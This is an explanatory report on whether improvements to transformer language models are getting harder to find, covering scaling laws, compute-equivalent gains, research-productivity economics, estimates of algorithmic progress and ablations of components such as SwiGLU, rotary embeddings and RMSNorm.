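# Are improvements to transformer language models getting harder to find?

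## What fishing-out means and how a gain is measured

Nearly every large language model in use today is a transformer, a type of neural network. Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues introduced the design in 2017 in *Attention Is All You Need*. The model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step adds some information from earlier tokens to each token, a feed-forward step processes each token separately, and normalization keeps the numbers in a range where training is stable. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what each layer does, to raise the probability of the actual next token. The optimizer is the rule for making those adjustments.

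Researchers have replaced many parts of the transformer since 2017, but its overall design is the same. Some of them conclude that ideas for improving it are running out, and that recent models are strong because of more data, larger scale and extra training after the first stage. They attribute this to fishing-out, in which people find the easiest ideas in a field first, so each further gain takes more research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) names two easy gains that AI research has already made and cannot make again: removing duplicated text from web training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training text.

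Fishing-out is a claim about gain per unit of effort, so testing it requires measuring both. Gain is easier to measure than effort.

### Loss, training compute and scaling laws

A model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. Lower is better, but no model can reach zero because text is not fully predictable. For example, a sentence that begins "She opened the" can continue in many ways. The lowest achievable loss is called the irreducible loss, and the rest of a model's loss is its reducible loss.

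Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training. A transformer with $N$ weights that learns from $D$ tokens needs about $6ND$ of them, an approximation that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, take over from earlier work. A scaling law is a fitted formula that ties these quantities to loss. The best-known one, from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022, has the form

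$$L = E + \frac{a}{N^{p}} + \frac{b}{D^{q}}$$

where $E$ is the irreducible loss. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grows. If a developer splits the compute well between the two, reducible loss falls as a power of compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained a series of small modern transformers, from 1.6 million to 29 million weights, and fitted

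$$L - 1.9 = 86.2 \times C^{-0.093}$$

Because the exponent is small, lowering loss takes large increases in compute. Ten times the compute cuts the reducible part of the loss by 19%, and halving that part takes roughly 1,700 times the compute.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Improvements other than added compute can be measured by how much compute would have produced the same result. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) calls this measure the compute-equivalent gain. It is meant for comparing techniques that improve different benchmarks, where a few points on one test may mean more than a few points on another. Researchers first measure the performance of a model with training compute $C$, with and without the improvement. They then estimate the training compute $C'$ that the old method would have needed to match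 the improved performance. The gain is $C'/C$.

Take a new component that cuts reducible loss by 2%. Under the fitted law above, a developer who kept the old component would have to multiply compute by some factor $k$ to get the same cut, so

$$k^{-0.093} = 0.98, \qquad k = 0.98^{-1/0.093} \approx 1.24$$

The component is worth 24% more compute, although the drop in raw loss looks small. At $10^{17}$ FLOP, the formula gives a total loss of 4.16, and the component would lower it to 4.12. By the same arithmetic, a 1% cut is worth 1.11 times the compute, a 5% cut 1.74 times, and a 10% cut 3.1 times.

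Small differences in the inputs change these figures a lot. If the 2% refers to total loss instead of reducible loss, the component in the example is worth about 1.5 times the compute. Gundlach and colleagues obtained an exponent of 0.093, but they note that Hoffmann's team obtained 0.154 with a different tokenizer and different data. With the larger exponent, the same 2% cut in reducible loss is worth only 1.14 times the compute. Two laboratories could therefore get the same percentage fall in loss from the same component but report gains of 14% and 24%.

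The measure has other limits. It applies to one test and one family of models, and Davidson and colleagues warn that a gain of 5 on a benchmark does not make a technique as useful overall as five times the compute. For example, teaching a model to use a calculator helps with arithmetic, while more training tends to help with nearly everything. If the old method levels off below the new method's score, no amount of compute would let it catch up, and the gain is undefined. Some gains also grow with scale, so Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain as a function of compute rather than a single number.

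Effective compute is the gain multiplied by the actual training compute. If a laboratory uses $10^{24}$ FLOP with methods ten times as efficient as a reference method, its effective compute is $10^{25}$ FLOP, the amount the reference method would have needed to match the result. The research institute Epoch AI points out that the idea only partly works for distillation, where one model learns from the outputs of another, usually larger, model. The smaller model reaches a given level with little compute, but only because somebody has already trained the larger one. Distillation alone does not let a laboratory with a fixed compute budget surpass its best model.

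### The research equation

Effort enters through an equation that economists devised to explain growth in whole economies. Tadepalli applies it to AI:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta R^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the level of technology, which can stand for software efficiency, the compute-equivalent gain of today's methods over some fixed older method. The left side is how fast $A$ rises. $R$ is research effort, and $\delta$ is a constant that sets the units. The exponent $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1 and accounts for duplication, because doubling the researchers less than doubles the progress when two teams work on the same idea. The exponent $\beta$ expresses how quickly ideas get harder to find.

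The meaning of $\beta$ is easier to see after dividing both sides by $A$, which turns the left side into a percentage growth rate:

$$g_A = \delta R^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

If $\beta$ is zero, a constant research staff produces the same percentage improvement every year. If $\beta$ is above zero, the percentage shrinks as $A$ rises, and keeping it steady requires more research effort. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, explains that when $\beta$ is between 0 and 1, past discoveries still make researchers more productive in absolute terms, but not by enough to keep the percentage steady.

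Now suppose that efficiency and effort have both grown at constant rates for a while. For $g_A$ to stay constant, $R^{\lambda}$ must grow exactly as fast as $A^{\beta}$, so $\lambda g_R = \beta g_A$. Rearranging gives the returns parameter:

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{g_A}{g_R}$$

So $r$ is growth in efficiency divided by growth in research effort. Over such a period, cumulative effort grows at the same rate as yearly effort, so $r$ is also the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative effort doubles. Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much effort as the one before. That is 1.4 times as much when $r = 2$, twice as much when $r = 1$, and four times as much when $r = 0.5$.

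If AI systems did the research themselves, progress would speed up with $r$ above 1 and slow down with $r$ below 1. With a fixed stock of computer chips, doubling software efficiency would double the amount of research those chips can do, so $R$ would rise in proportion to $A$, and the growth rate would be proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. If $r$ is above 1, meaning $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, every improvement speeds up the next, and the result is a software intelligence explosion. If $r$ is below 1, each round of progress yields less research than the next round requires, and growth slows. Published estimates of $r$ fall on both sides of 1. Tadepalli adds that AI must also take over a growing share of research tasks quickly enough, because otherwise the tasks that only humans can do will hold back the rest.

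### Three claims that are easy to run together

People who say transformer research is drying up may mean that each gain takes more effort than the last, that the returns themselves are getting worse, or that a lack of compute is slowing progress. These claims have different consequences, and different evidence bears on each.

**Rising effort** corresponds to $\beta$ above zero with $r$ constant in the equation. If efficiency and the research staff both double every year, and the first doubling of efficiency takes 100 researcher-years, the next takes 200 and the one after that 400. Efficiency plotted on a logarithmic scale is a straight line, even though each doubling takes twice as much effort as the one before. Steady exponential progress that depends on exponentially growing effort therefore involves fishing-out in this sense.

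Computer chips are the standard example. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, a steady growth rate of 35% a year. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If $\beta$ had been zero, that much extra effort would have made chip density grow up to 18 times faster, but its growth rate stayed the same. Jones converts these figures into a $\beta$ of about 0.2 for chips, against about 3 for the American economy as a whole. With $\lambda$ taken as 1, $r$ is 5 for chips and a third for the economy. Each doubling of chip density thus took only about 15% more effort than the previous one, so ideas were getting harder to find even though $r$ was far above 1.

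Bloom and colleagues found falling research productivity almost everywhere they looked, including in efforts to raise crop yields and reduce deaths from cancer and heart disease, and at more than 85% of the firms in their sample. They count ideas as proportional improvements, and say that a more accurate title for their paper would have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" It would be surprising if transformers were an exception. Tadepalli estimates that research staff at leading AI laboratories have more than doubled each year since late 2022. If efficiency has improved at a constant rate over that time, $\beta$ is above zero. A rate of improvement that rose in proportion to effort, after allowing for duplication, would be evidence that steady improvement does not require rising effort.

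**Falling returns** is the stronger claim that $r$ itself declines as a paradigm ages. The equation with fixed exponents cannot produce this decline, which would require a $\beta$ that increases over time or a ceiling on how efficient a transformer can become. Where each doubling once took twice as much research effort as the last, later doublings might take three times as much, then six. A successor to the transformer could restore the returns, so the decline might not be permanent for AI as a whole. Bloom and colleagues consider the possibility that each line of technology has limited room for improvement and that growth continues because new lines open up, as electric power followed steam.

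The natural test is to plot efficiency against cumulative research effort, both on logarithmic scales. The slope is $r$. A straight line would mean that effort per gain is rising while $r$ stays constant, and a line that flattens would suggest that $r$ is falling. Plotting efficiency against calendar time can't distinguish a falling $r$ from slower growth in research effort. If that growth dropped from 100% a year to 20%, efficiency growth would eventually fall by nearly three quarters with $r$ unchanged. Ever smaller improvements are also weaker evidence of a falling $r$ than they seem, since many small gains that each take little effort can add up to the same $r$ as a few large ones that took years.

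**Compute shortage.** So far $R$ has stood for effort in general, but AI research needs compute to run experiments as well as people to think of them. If a laboratory hires faster than it adds compute, its gains per researcher can fall even while good ideas remain plentiful. Anyone who measured effort by headcount would see $r$ decline and might blame fishing-out. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* treats these as two separate causes of slower progress, one being that easy improvements are found early and the other that a fixed amount of computing power limits how many experiments can run in parallel.

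Compute also affects which ideas researchers recognize as good. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, compare a new method with its predecessor at two levels of compute. Some methods help about equally at both levels, while others do little or even harm performance at the lower level but bring large benefits at the higher one. Researchers who can run only small experiments would discard methods of the second kind. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute hinder the discovery of such gains as well as their use. Epoch AI gives the example of training on human feedback, which would plausibly have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2 but became very important at the scale of GPT-4.

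The best evidence that a shortage of compute is slowing progress would come from giving similar research teams different amounts of compute and finding that the teams with more discovered much more. Methods that fail in small trials but succeed in large ones would also support this explanation. A steady supply of improvements that come from experiments using little compute and still work at full scale would count against it. Where even a modest budget covers hundreds of complete training runs, a compute shortage is a poor explanation for slowing progress, and a decline in gains per unit of effort would be much better evidence of falling returns.

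## Has progress slowed since 2017? The overall record

Two surveys from early 2026 cover the same models but leave very different impressions. In *How LLMs Keep on Getting Better*, Skarupke (2026) finds that the code of a current open model still looks like the 2017 transformer, but almost every detail has changed. He expects small improvements in many directions to keep adding up, with or without a breakthrough. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have improved training efficiency less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. This estimate excludes the transformer itself and the 2022 correction of the balance between model size and training text.

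### Many changes, and a guess at their worth

Skarupke's list of changes mostly covers the two years up to January 2026. Meta's Llama 3 could take in 8,192 tokens at once, and its successor Llama 3.1 could take in 128,000. Vocabularies grew from 32,000 tokens in Llama 2 to 201,000 in OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Some developers now store weights in a 4-bit format with only 15 distinct values. Others added "attention sinks", which let an attention step ignore every earlier token when none of them matters. Skarupke doubts that models would be much worse without attention sinks, and he says the same of most items on his list. He doesn't measure how much each item helps, so the list is good evidence that research is active but only weak evidence of how much it improves models.

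Byrnes sorts the changes into five groups:

- Changes to the core learning algorithm. He credits mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of a layer's many sub-networks, with a factor of 2 or 3. He gives five smaller refinements less than 1.5 between them, and allows another 2 for whatever he has missed. The product is at most 9.
- Techniques that make long inputs practical. He thinks these are very important but has no figure for them.
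- Optimizations for particular chips and training setups. Tuning a careless first version might make it 20 times faster, but these gains have a ceiling, since nobody can use more than 100% of a chip.
- Better data, including examples written by paid experts and text that larger models generate for smaller ones.
- Changes that add abilities rather than save compute, such as training on human feedback, long reasoning before an answer, and handling images.

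The optimizations are easy to count twice. Suppose a laboratory buys more chips, the share of their capacity that it can use drops from 60% to 40%, and its engineers bring it back to 60%. The engineers might reasonably report a 1.5-fold gain. But multiplying that gain by the growth in compute counts the same progress twice, because the laboratory uses its chips no better than it did before the purchase. Byrnes suspects that such double-counting partly explains why Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed a much higher rate of about 4× a year.

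Byrnes acknowledges that his estimate is weak. He wrote the post quickly, has never trained a language model, and raised his figure from 3–5 to 10 after readers objected. Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't contradict Skarupke. Ten improvements, each equivalent to using 1.25 times as much compute, multiply to 9.3, so researchers could have found a useful refinement nearly every year and stayed below Byrnes's limit.

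### The cost of matching GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for a week, for about $43,000. In January 2026, a model trained with Andrej Karpathy's small open-source project nanochat beat GPT-2's average score on 22 benchmarks after three hours of training on eight Nvidia H100 chips, for about $73. In *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, Karpathy (2026) attributes the roughly 600-fold fall in cost to better hardware, software, algorithms and data, but doesn't estimate how much each contributed.

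Byrnes suggests dividing the 600× fall into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from the core learning algorithm, 2.5× from optimizations and 8× from better data. On a logarithmic scale, the core algorithm accounts for a quarter of the fall, and hardware and data together account for about 60%. Only the total is based on actual training runs. Byrnes chose the four factors to be plausible and to multiply to 600, and says he did not check them closely.

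Later nanochat records give firmer evidence about data. According to nanochat's table, switching to a different training text, Nvidia's ClimbMix, cut the time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.76 to 2.02 hours in early March 2026, a 1.37-fold speedup. Lower numerical precision and a larger batch size had cut it from 3.04 to 2.76 hours in February. nanochat's *Leaderboard* lists one more record, in which changes that an automated research program found on a smaller model cut the time from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. The new dataset therefore gained more than all the other changes of those six weeks combined. It was not easy to find, since Karpathy had tried three other datasets without success. The benchmark score is also noisy. He repeated the ClimbMix run seven times, and three runs fell short of GPT-2, although the average was just above it.

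### The historical baseline

Most discussions of the overall rate of progress start from a study by Ho and colleagues. They collected results for more than 400 language models on three standard English text datasets, and had enough information to use 231 of the models, published between 2012 and 2023. Slightly under half were transformers. Most of the others were recurrent networks, an older design that processes text one token at a time.

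They took Hoffmann's scaling law and let each weight and each token of training text count for more as the years went by:

$$L = \frac{a}{(N e^{g_N t})^{p}} + \frac{b}{(D e^{g_D t})^{q}}$$

Here $t$ is the number of years since a reference date, $g_N$ is the yearly growth in how efficiently models use their weights, and $g_D$ is the same for data. The formula omits the irreducible loss because they could not estimate it reliably from their data, and including it made little difference. Compute is proportional to $N$ times $D$, so effective compute grows at the rate $g_N + g_D$ even if actual compute stays the same. The compute needed for a fixed loss then halves every $\ln 2/(g_N + g_D)$ years.

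Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every 8 months, which is a 2.8-fold reduction each year. The version published at the NeurIPS conference gives a 90% confidence interval of around 2 to 22 months, or a 1.5-fold to 64-fold reduction per year. Their first draft gave a narrower 95% interval of 5 to 14 months.

Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, the trend gives an algorithmic gain of about 22,000-fold. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so it accounts for most of the growth in effective compute. A separate calculation, which averages each factor's contribution to the fall in loss, attributes 60–95% to compute and 5–40% to algorithms. The transformer alone contributed a factor of about 10, so all other improvements would have to contribute the remaining factor of 2,300. Eight years at the same rate would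 bring a gain of about 4,000-fold, compared with Byrnes's figure of 10-fold for the core algorithm. Part of this gap arises because Ho and colleagues include better data and the 2022 correction in their rate. They also warn that no comparison within their dataset approaches a 22,000-fold gain.

Ho and colleagues looked for a slowdown by fitting separate rates of algorithmic progress before and after a cutoff year, using each year from 2016 to 2020 in turn. The median rate was faster after the cutoff every time, though usually only slightly. Algorithms did contribute a smaller share of progress after the transformer arrived. They accounted for about 32% of the progress between a recurrent network of 2012 and an early transformer of 2018, but about 7% between that transformer and GPT-3. Ho and colleagues attribute the smaller share to faster growth in compute rather than a decline in innovation,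 because the rate of algorithmic progress shows no clear fall.

This is only modest evidence against a slowdown. The test has little statistical power, and because its last cutoff is in 2020 and its data end in 2023, it could easily miss a decline that began later. Ho and colleagues also made a more direct check by comparing models that reached similar performance between 2019 and 2023. The compute these models needed halved every 11 to 17 months, which is slower than the main estimate but well inside its interval.

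### Better methods and bigger budgets

The equation treats all laboratories as having equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, works out what happens if they don't. In his simplified case, with data as the only input, the true relationship is

$$\ln L = \ln b - q \ln D - q\,g_D\,t - q\,\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is how far a laboratory's methods are ahead of the average for that year. Nobody outside can observe $\varepsilon$, so researchers fit the equation without it. They estimate $q$ from how fast loss falls as data grows, and then divide the yearly fall in loss by $q$ to get the rate of progress.

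If the laboratories with the biggest budgets also have the best methods, part of the apparent benefit of more data is due to better methods. The estimate of $q$ is then too high, and the estimate of progress too low. Progress can also look faster than it was, if a laboratory with better methods trains on less data because it is already ahead of its competitors. Whitfill simulated both cases with the dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues. When the true rate was 45% a year, a correlation of 0.5 between data and methods led to an estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 led to an estimate of 93%. The exact figures depend on how much he let methods vary between laboratories.

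Some evidence supports the second case. Experiments that hold methods fixed give a $q$ of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues obtained about 0.04. Taken at face value, the gap means they overstated progress ninefold, and compute requirements halve every six years instead of every eight months. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two results could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their dataset. A ninefold correction is probably too large, because the direct comparison of models with similar performance, which doesn't use $q$, still gave a halving time of 11 to 17 months.

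Epoch AI collected estimates in February 2026 and found that the later ones are mostly higher. Its list includes the 2024 study and 2025 work by Scher, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, and by a second team led by Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 study. Ho also wrote Epoch AI's overview and added his own guess.

| Estimate | Fall in required compute per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
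| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| Ho's second team, 2025, main method | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| Ho's second team, 2025, direct comparison | 10× | 2× to 400× |
| Scher, 2025, overall judgement | 20× | 2× to 200× |
| Ho's own guess, 2026 | 10× | 2× to 50× |

The rise from 3× to 10× or 20× isn't evidence of acceleration, because the estimates measure different things. The 2024 study measured loss in pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from large text collections. The later ones measure capability and include some gains from post-training, the further training on examples, feedback and reinforcement learning. Some direct comparisons also rest on very few models, which makes them unreliable. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute, which would imply an implausible gain of $5^{12}$, or about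 244 million times, per year. None of the estimates suggests that progress has stopped, but their ranges are so wide that the rate could have halved without being detected.

### The best score for a given amount of compute

If methods and data keep improving, the best score developers can reach with a fixed amount of compute should keep rising. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tested this on about 7,000 models from 2022 to 2026, nearly all of them open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted a curve showing the score that only 2% of models exceed at each level of pretraining compute. They used this threshold instead of the best model's score because outliers are common. At $10^{24}$ FLOP, the curves give 56% on MMLU-Pro (a test of broad knowledge), 42% on GPQA (graduate-level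 science questions), and 54% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark.

They then fitted the curve to models from one period and checked it against models from the next, using four periods, the last ending in March 2025. The curve barely moved on MMLU-Pro, GPQA and two reasoning tests, BBH and MuSR. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, it moved early on. In mathematics, newer models kept scoring above the old curve, mainly those trained with large amounts of compute.

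Comparing neighbouring periods is a fairly weak test, because most of the periods last three months, and at 3× a year, efficiency would grow by only about 30% in that time. Zhang and colleagues call a curve stable if the share of newer models below it is within two percentage points of the intended 98%, so the share above it could double from 2% to 4% without counting as a shift. In a second test, which covers more time, they evaluated 2,400 further models released up to March 2026, including new families such as Qwen3 and Gemma-3. The curves from the older models still marked the upper limit almost everywhere except in mathematics. A year of progress at 3× should have been visible by then.

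This is the best evidence here that progress has slowed, at least for knowledge. Over a longer period, though, models have clearly improved at fixed compute. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (2025) scores far higher than GPT-3 (2020) on MMLU, the older version of MMLU-Pro, with the same training compute, and estimates a gain of 2–5× a year. Both findings could hold if most of that gain came before 2024, or if closed models kept improving while open ones did not, since Zhang and colleagues had few closed models with known compute. The progress in mathematics also shows that methods and data kept improving in some areas. Zhang and colleagues find that models before post-training already score close to the curve on MMLU-Pro but far below it in mathematics, so post-training can raise mathematics scores much more.

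### Why the total hides its sources

Gains from different sources multiply, so faster gains from one can hide a slowdown in another. Suppose that each year better core methods cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.5 and better data cuts it by a factor of 2, for a total factor of 3. If the factor for core methods later falls to 1.1 while the factor for data rises to 2.7, the total is still about 3, even though improvements to the transformer itself have nearly stopped. Ho and colleagues cannot separate the two sources in their estimate, because better text and better use of the same text both appear as greater data efficiency.

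The measured rate can also keep rising without new ideas. Byrnes imagines a transformer that is $N$ times as efficient as a recurrent network at 2018 scale and $10N$ times as efficient at 2025 scale. Developers who only trained the same transformer with more compute would appear to gain another factor of 10 in efficiency, or 39% a year. Gundlach and colleagues conclude from experiments that gains which grow with scale explain much of the historical record. They also report that the same series of models can show exponential progress against one baseline and none against another. Ho and colleagues tried equations in which the benefit of scale changes over time. These fitted the data about as well as their preferred equation, so past results alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

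A fall in the total would be just as ambiguous. If much of the measured gain comes from scaling up a few old ideas, it will shrink when compute grows more slowly, no matter how many good ideas researchers are still finding. To learn which source of gains is shrinking, researchers have to change one component at a time, hold the data and compute fixed, and measure the difference. For judging single innovations, Ho and colleagues recommend experiments over their own method.

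## Small refinements: activation, position encoding and normalization

The small parts of a transformer layer are easy to test separately, because researchers can swap one and leave the rest of the model unchanged. Four such changes have become standard in open models: gated feed-forward layers, rotary position embeddings, a simpler form of normalization, and normalization before each step of a layer instead of after it. All four date from 2018 to 2021.

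### What each refinement replaced

In the 2017 design, the feed-forward step multiplies a token's list of numbers $x$ by a matrix of weights, sets every negative result to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix. Without the constant terms, that is

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\, xW_1)\,W_2$$

The rule in the middle is the activation function. Without one, the two multiplications would collapse into a single one. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested several replacements, including one called SwiGLU:

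$$\text{FFN}(x) = \big(\text{Swish}(xW) \otimes xV\big)\,W_2, \qquad \text{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying matching entries. The Swish term acts as a gate that sets, for each token, how much of each entry of $xV$ gets through. The third matrix adds weights, so Shazeer cut the layer's width from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep size and compute equal. The loss fell from 1.677 to 1.636, or 2.4%. Swish without a gate didn't help (1.683), while a gate with no activation function reached 1.648, so most of the gain comes from the multiplication. Shazeer had no explanation and credited "divine benevolence". *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), which studies how gating affects training, still calls the reasons poorly understood.

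Rotary embeddings changed how a model represents the order of its tokens. In attention, the model computes a query vector and a key vector for each token, and the dot product of one token's query with another's key determines how much information passes between them. This calculation does not depend on token order. Vaswani and colleagues therefore added a fixed pattern of sines and cosines to each token's vector to mark its absolute position, but in language the distance between two tokens usually matters more.

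Jianlin Su's rotary embeddings (2021) supply that distance directly. The method splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. If $q$ and $k$ are matching pairs in complex notation, from a query at position $m$ and a key at position $n$, they contribute

$$\text{Re}\big[(q\,e^{im\theta})(k\,e^{in\theta})^{*}\big] = \text{Re}\big[q\,k^{*}e^{i(m-n)\theta}\big]$$

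to the dot product. Here $\theta$ is a fixed angle per position, and the star marks the complex conjugate. Only the distance $m-n$ remains, so two words three tokens apart get the same adjustment anywhere in a document. The rotation also leaves the length of each vector unchanged, as *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) points out. In EleutherAI's *rotary embeddings*, a post by an open research group, the method matched or beat every other available one across a wide range of setups.

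The other two refinements concern normalization. Layer normalization, the 2017 choice, subtracts the mean $\mu$ of a token's $n$ numbers and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, suspected that only the rescaling matters, and dropped the subtraction:

$$\frac{a_i-\mu}{\sigma}\,g_i \quad\longrightarrow\quad \frac{a_i}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_j a_j^2}}\,g_i$$

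where $g_i$ is a learned weight. Their version, RMSNorm, did about as well as layer normalization and cut running time by 7% to 64%, depending on the model.

Placement matters more than the formula. If $F$ is an attention or feed-forward step, the 2017 design (post-norm) and its successor (pre-norm) compute

$$\text{post-norm: } \text{Norm}\big(x + F(x)\big) \qquad\qquad \text{pre-norm: } x + F\big(\text{Norm}(x)\big)$$

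Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, proved for a simplified model that post-norm produces large gradients near the output when training begins, so large early steps can ruin the training run. Developers avoided this with a warm-up, in which the learning rate (the size of the optimizer's steps) starts near zero and rises slowly. On a German-to-English translation task, a post-norm model scored about 34 out of 100 on BLEU with 4,000 steps of warm-up and 8.45 with none. With 500 steps it scored 31.16, but doubling the peak learning rate cut that to 2.77. Pre-norm models without any warm-up did about as well as post-norm models with it.

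Query-key normalization, a later addition, applies RMSNorm to queries and keys before the dot product. This keeps attention scores from growing without limit.

### What each one is worth

Gundlach and colleagues measured what these refinements contributed with ablations, which remove or revert one component at a time. They started from a modern transformer with 3.6 million weights and tuned the learning rate for each altered version. They compared the training compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach.

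| Change | Introduced | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm instead of post-norm | about 2018 | 1.87× |
| RMSNorm instead of layer normalization | 2019 | 1.09× |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU, a smooth activation function | 2020 | 1.17× |
| Rotary instead of sine-and-cosine positions | 2021 | 1.44× |

Different schedules for lowering the learning rate changed the compute needed by less than 5%. These gains are in tiny models, since a loss of 5.3 is very high and a transformer reaches it with about $10^{15}$ FLOP. The models also read only 128 tokens at a time, and Gundlach and colleagues expect the gain from rotary position encoding to depend on that length. But they found that as compute grows, old and new versions improve at nearly the same rate, which makes the small scale less of a concern.

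In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson and colleagues instead added components to a plain model. They trained each version for 50,000 steps and counted how many steps it needed to match the plain model's final loss. Layer normalization cut the steps needed by a factor of 1.84 at about 50 million weights and 1.42 at 110 million. Rotary embeddings cut them by factors of 1.87 and 1.35 at the same two sizes.

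Both gains are smaller in the larger model, but this is weak evidence that they fade with scale, because the two sizes are close together and the measure is sensitive to the shape of the training curve. At 110 million weights, the rotary model finished with a lower loss than the one with layer normalization (3.40 against 3.50), yet its measured gain was smaller because it took longer to pass the plain model's final loss of 3.54.

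### Why the gains overlap

If the gains in the table were independent, a transformer without any of them would need 3.55 times the compute of a modern one, counting the small effect of the schedule. Gundlach and colleagues built that model and measured a factor of 1.33. They also compared the modern transformer with a recurrent network. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from switching to a transformer, predicted a factor of 21.7, but they measured 7.9. The step from the recurrent network to the transformer without the refinements accounts for a factor of about 6 in both figures, so nearly all of the shortfall is in the small refinements.

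Gains from two changes can fail to multiply because both changes solve the same problem. Suppose two changes each fix the same instability, and either one alone saves a third of the compute when added to an old model, a 1.5× gain. Adding both still gives 1.5×, not 2.25×, because the first change has already fixed the instability.

Components can also depend on each other, and Gundlach and colleagues favour this explanation. They compare it to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might do worse than in the original. Consistent with this, reverting only the placement of normalization, to post-norm, multiplied the compute needed by 1.87, while reverting everything multiplied it by only 1.33. Post-norm therefore did less harm alongside the older components it was designed for.

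Adding parts one at a time to an old model overstates their combined benefit when the parts solve the same problem, and removing them one at a time from a modern model overstates it when they depend on each other. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* reports that the first effect was small for layer normalization, rotary embeddings and FlashAttention, a faster way to run the same attention calculation. Based on their separate gains, the expected combined gain was 3.65× in the smaller model and 1.92× in the larger, and the measured gains were 3.48× and 1.80×.

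The overlap that Gundlach and colleagues found may also be smaller than it looks. The factor of 1.33 comes from curves fitted across many model sizes. Individual training runs, which the single-component figures are based on, give 2.7, much closer to the predicted 3.55. Byrnes guessed that five small refinements were worth less than 1.5× together, a limit that falls between 1.33 and 2.7.

### Most proposals fail, and did in 2021

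Researchers proposed many more refinements than became standard. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, rebuilt several dozen proposals in one Google codebase and trained most of them in models of about 223 million weights, with the same settings throughout. Most did not help, but SwiGLU lowered the loss from 1.838 to 1.789, and RMSNorm lowered it to 1.821 and made training 5% faster. The other changes that helped were mostly small too, or else they added weights or computation or had been developed in the same codebase.

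Mistakes in rebuilding the proposals are an unlikely explanation. Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code, and all six who replied approved it. Poor tuning is harder to rule out. When the researchers tried 25 configurations of one failed design, the Universal Transformer, its loss fell from 2.40 to 2.265, still worse than the standard model's 2.182. They concluded that many improvements depend on details of the code they were first tested in.

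A high failure rate is evidence of fishing-out only if it has risen. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) provide a later figure in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*. They tested 19 changes, most of them newer, in models of 1.2 billion weights, and scored the models on 12 benchmarks instead of by loss. They trained the baseline three times to measure how much its score varies by chance. Six changes beat the baseline by more than chance would normally explain, seven made no clear difference, and six made the model worse.

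Two improvements remained significant after a correction for the number of changes tested. Softpick, which gives weak matches in attention a weight of exactly zero, added 0.9 percentage points. HybridNorm, which normalizes before attention but after the feed-forward step, added 0.7. Zhao and colleagues summarize the 2021 result as about five useful changes out of more than 40, so two out of 19 is not a clear decline. The comparison is rough because they chose their changes by hand and used a stricter test.

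Their benchmark results also show a weakness in ablations that measure only loss. Replacing the softmax function in attention with a sigmoid raised the loss by just 2.4% but lowered accuracy by 16 points. Improvements in loss from changes to attention may therefore be poor evidence of what a model can do.

### Stability at larger scale

Some refinements mainly keep training from breaking down, so their value can't be measured on a small model that trains reliably without them. Gundlach and colleagues make this point about RMSNorm and learning-rate schedules, which barely reduce the compute needed but make training more reliable.

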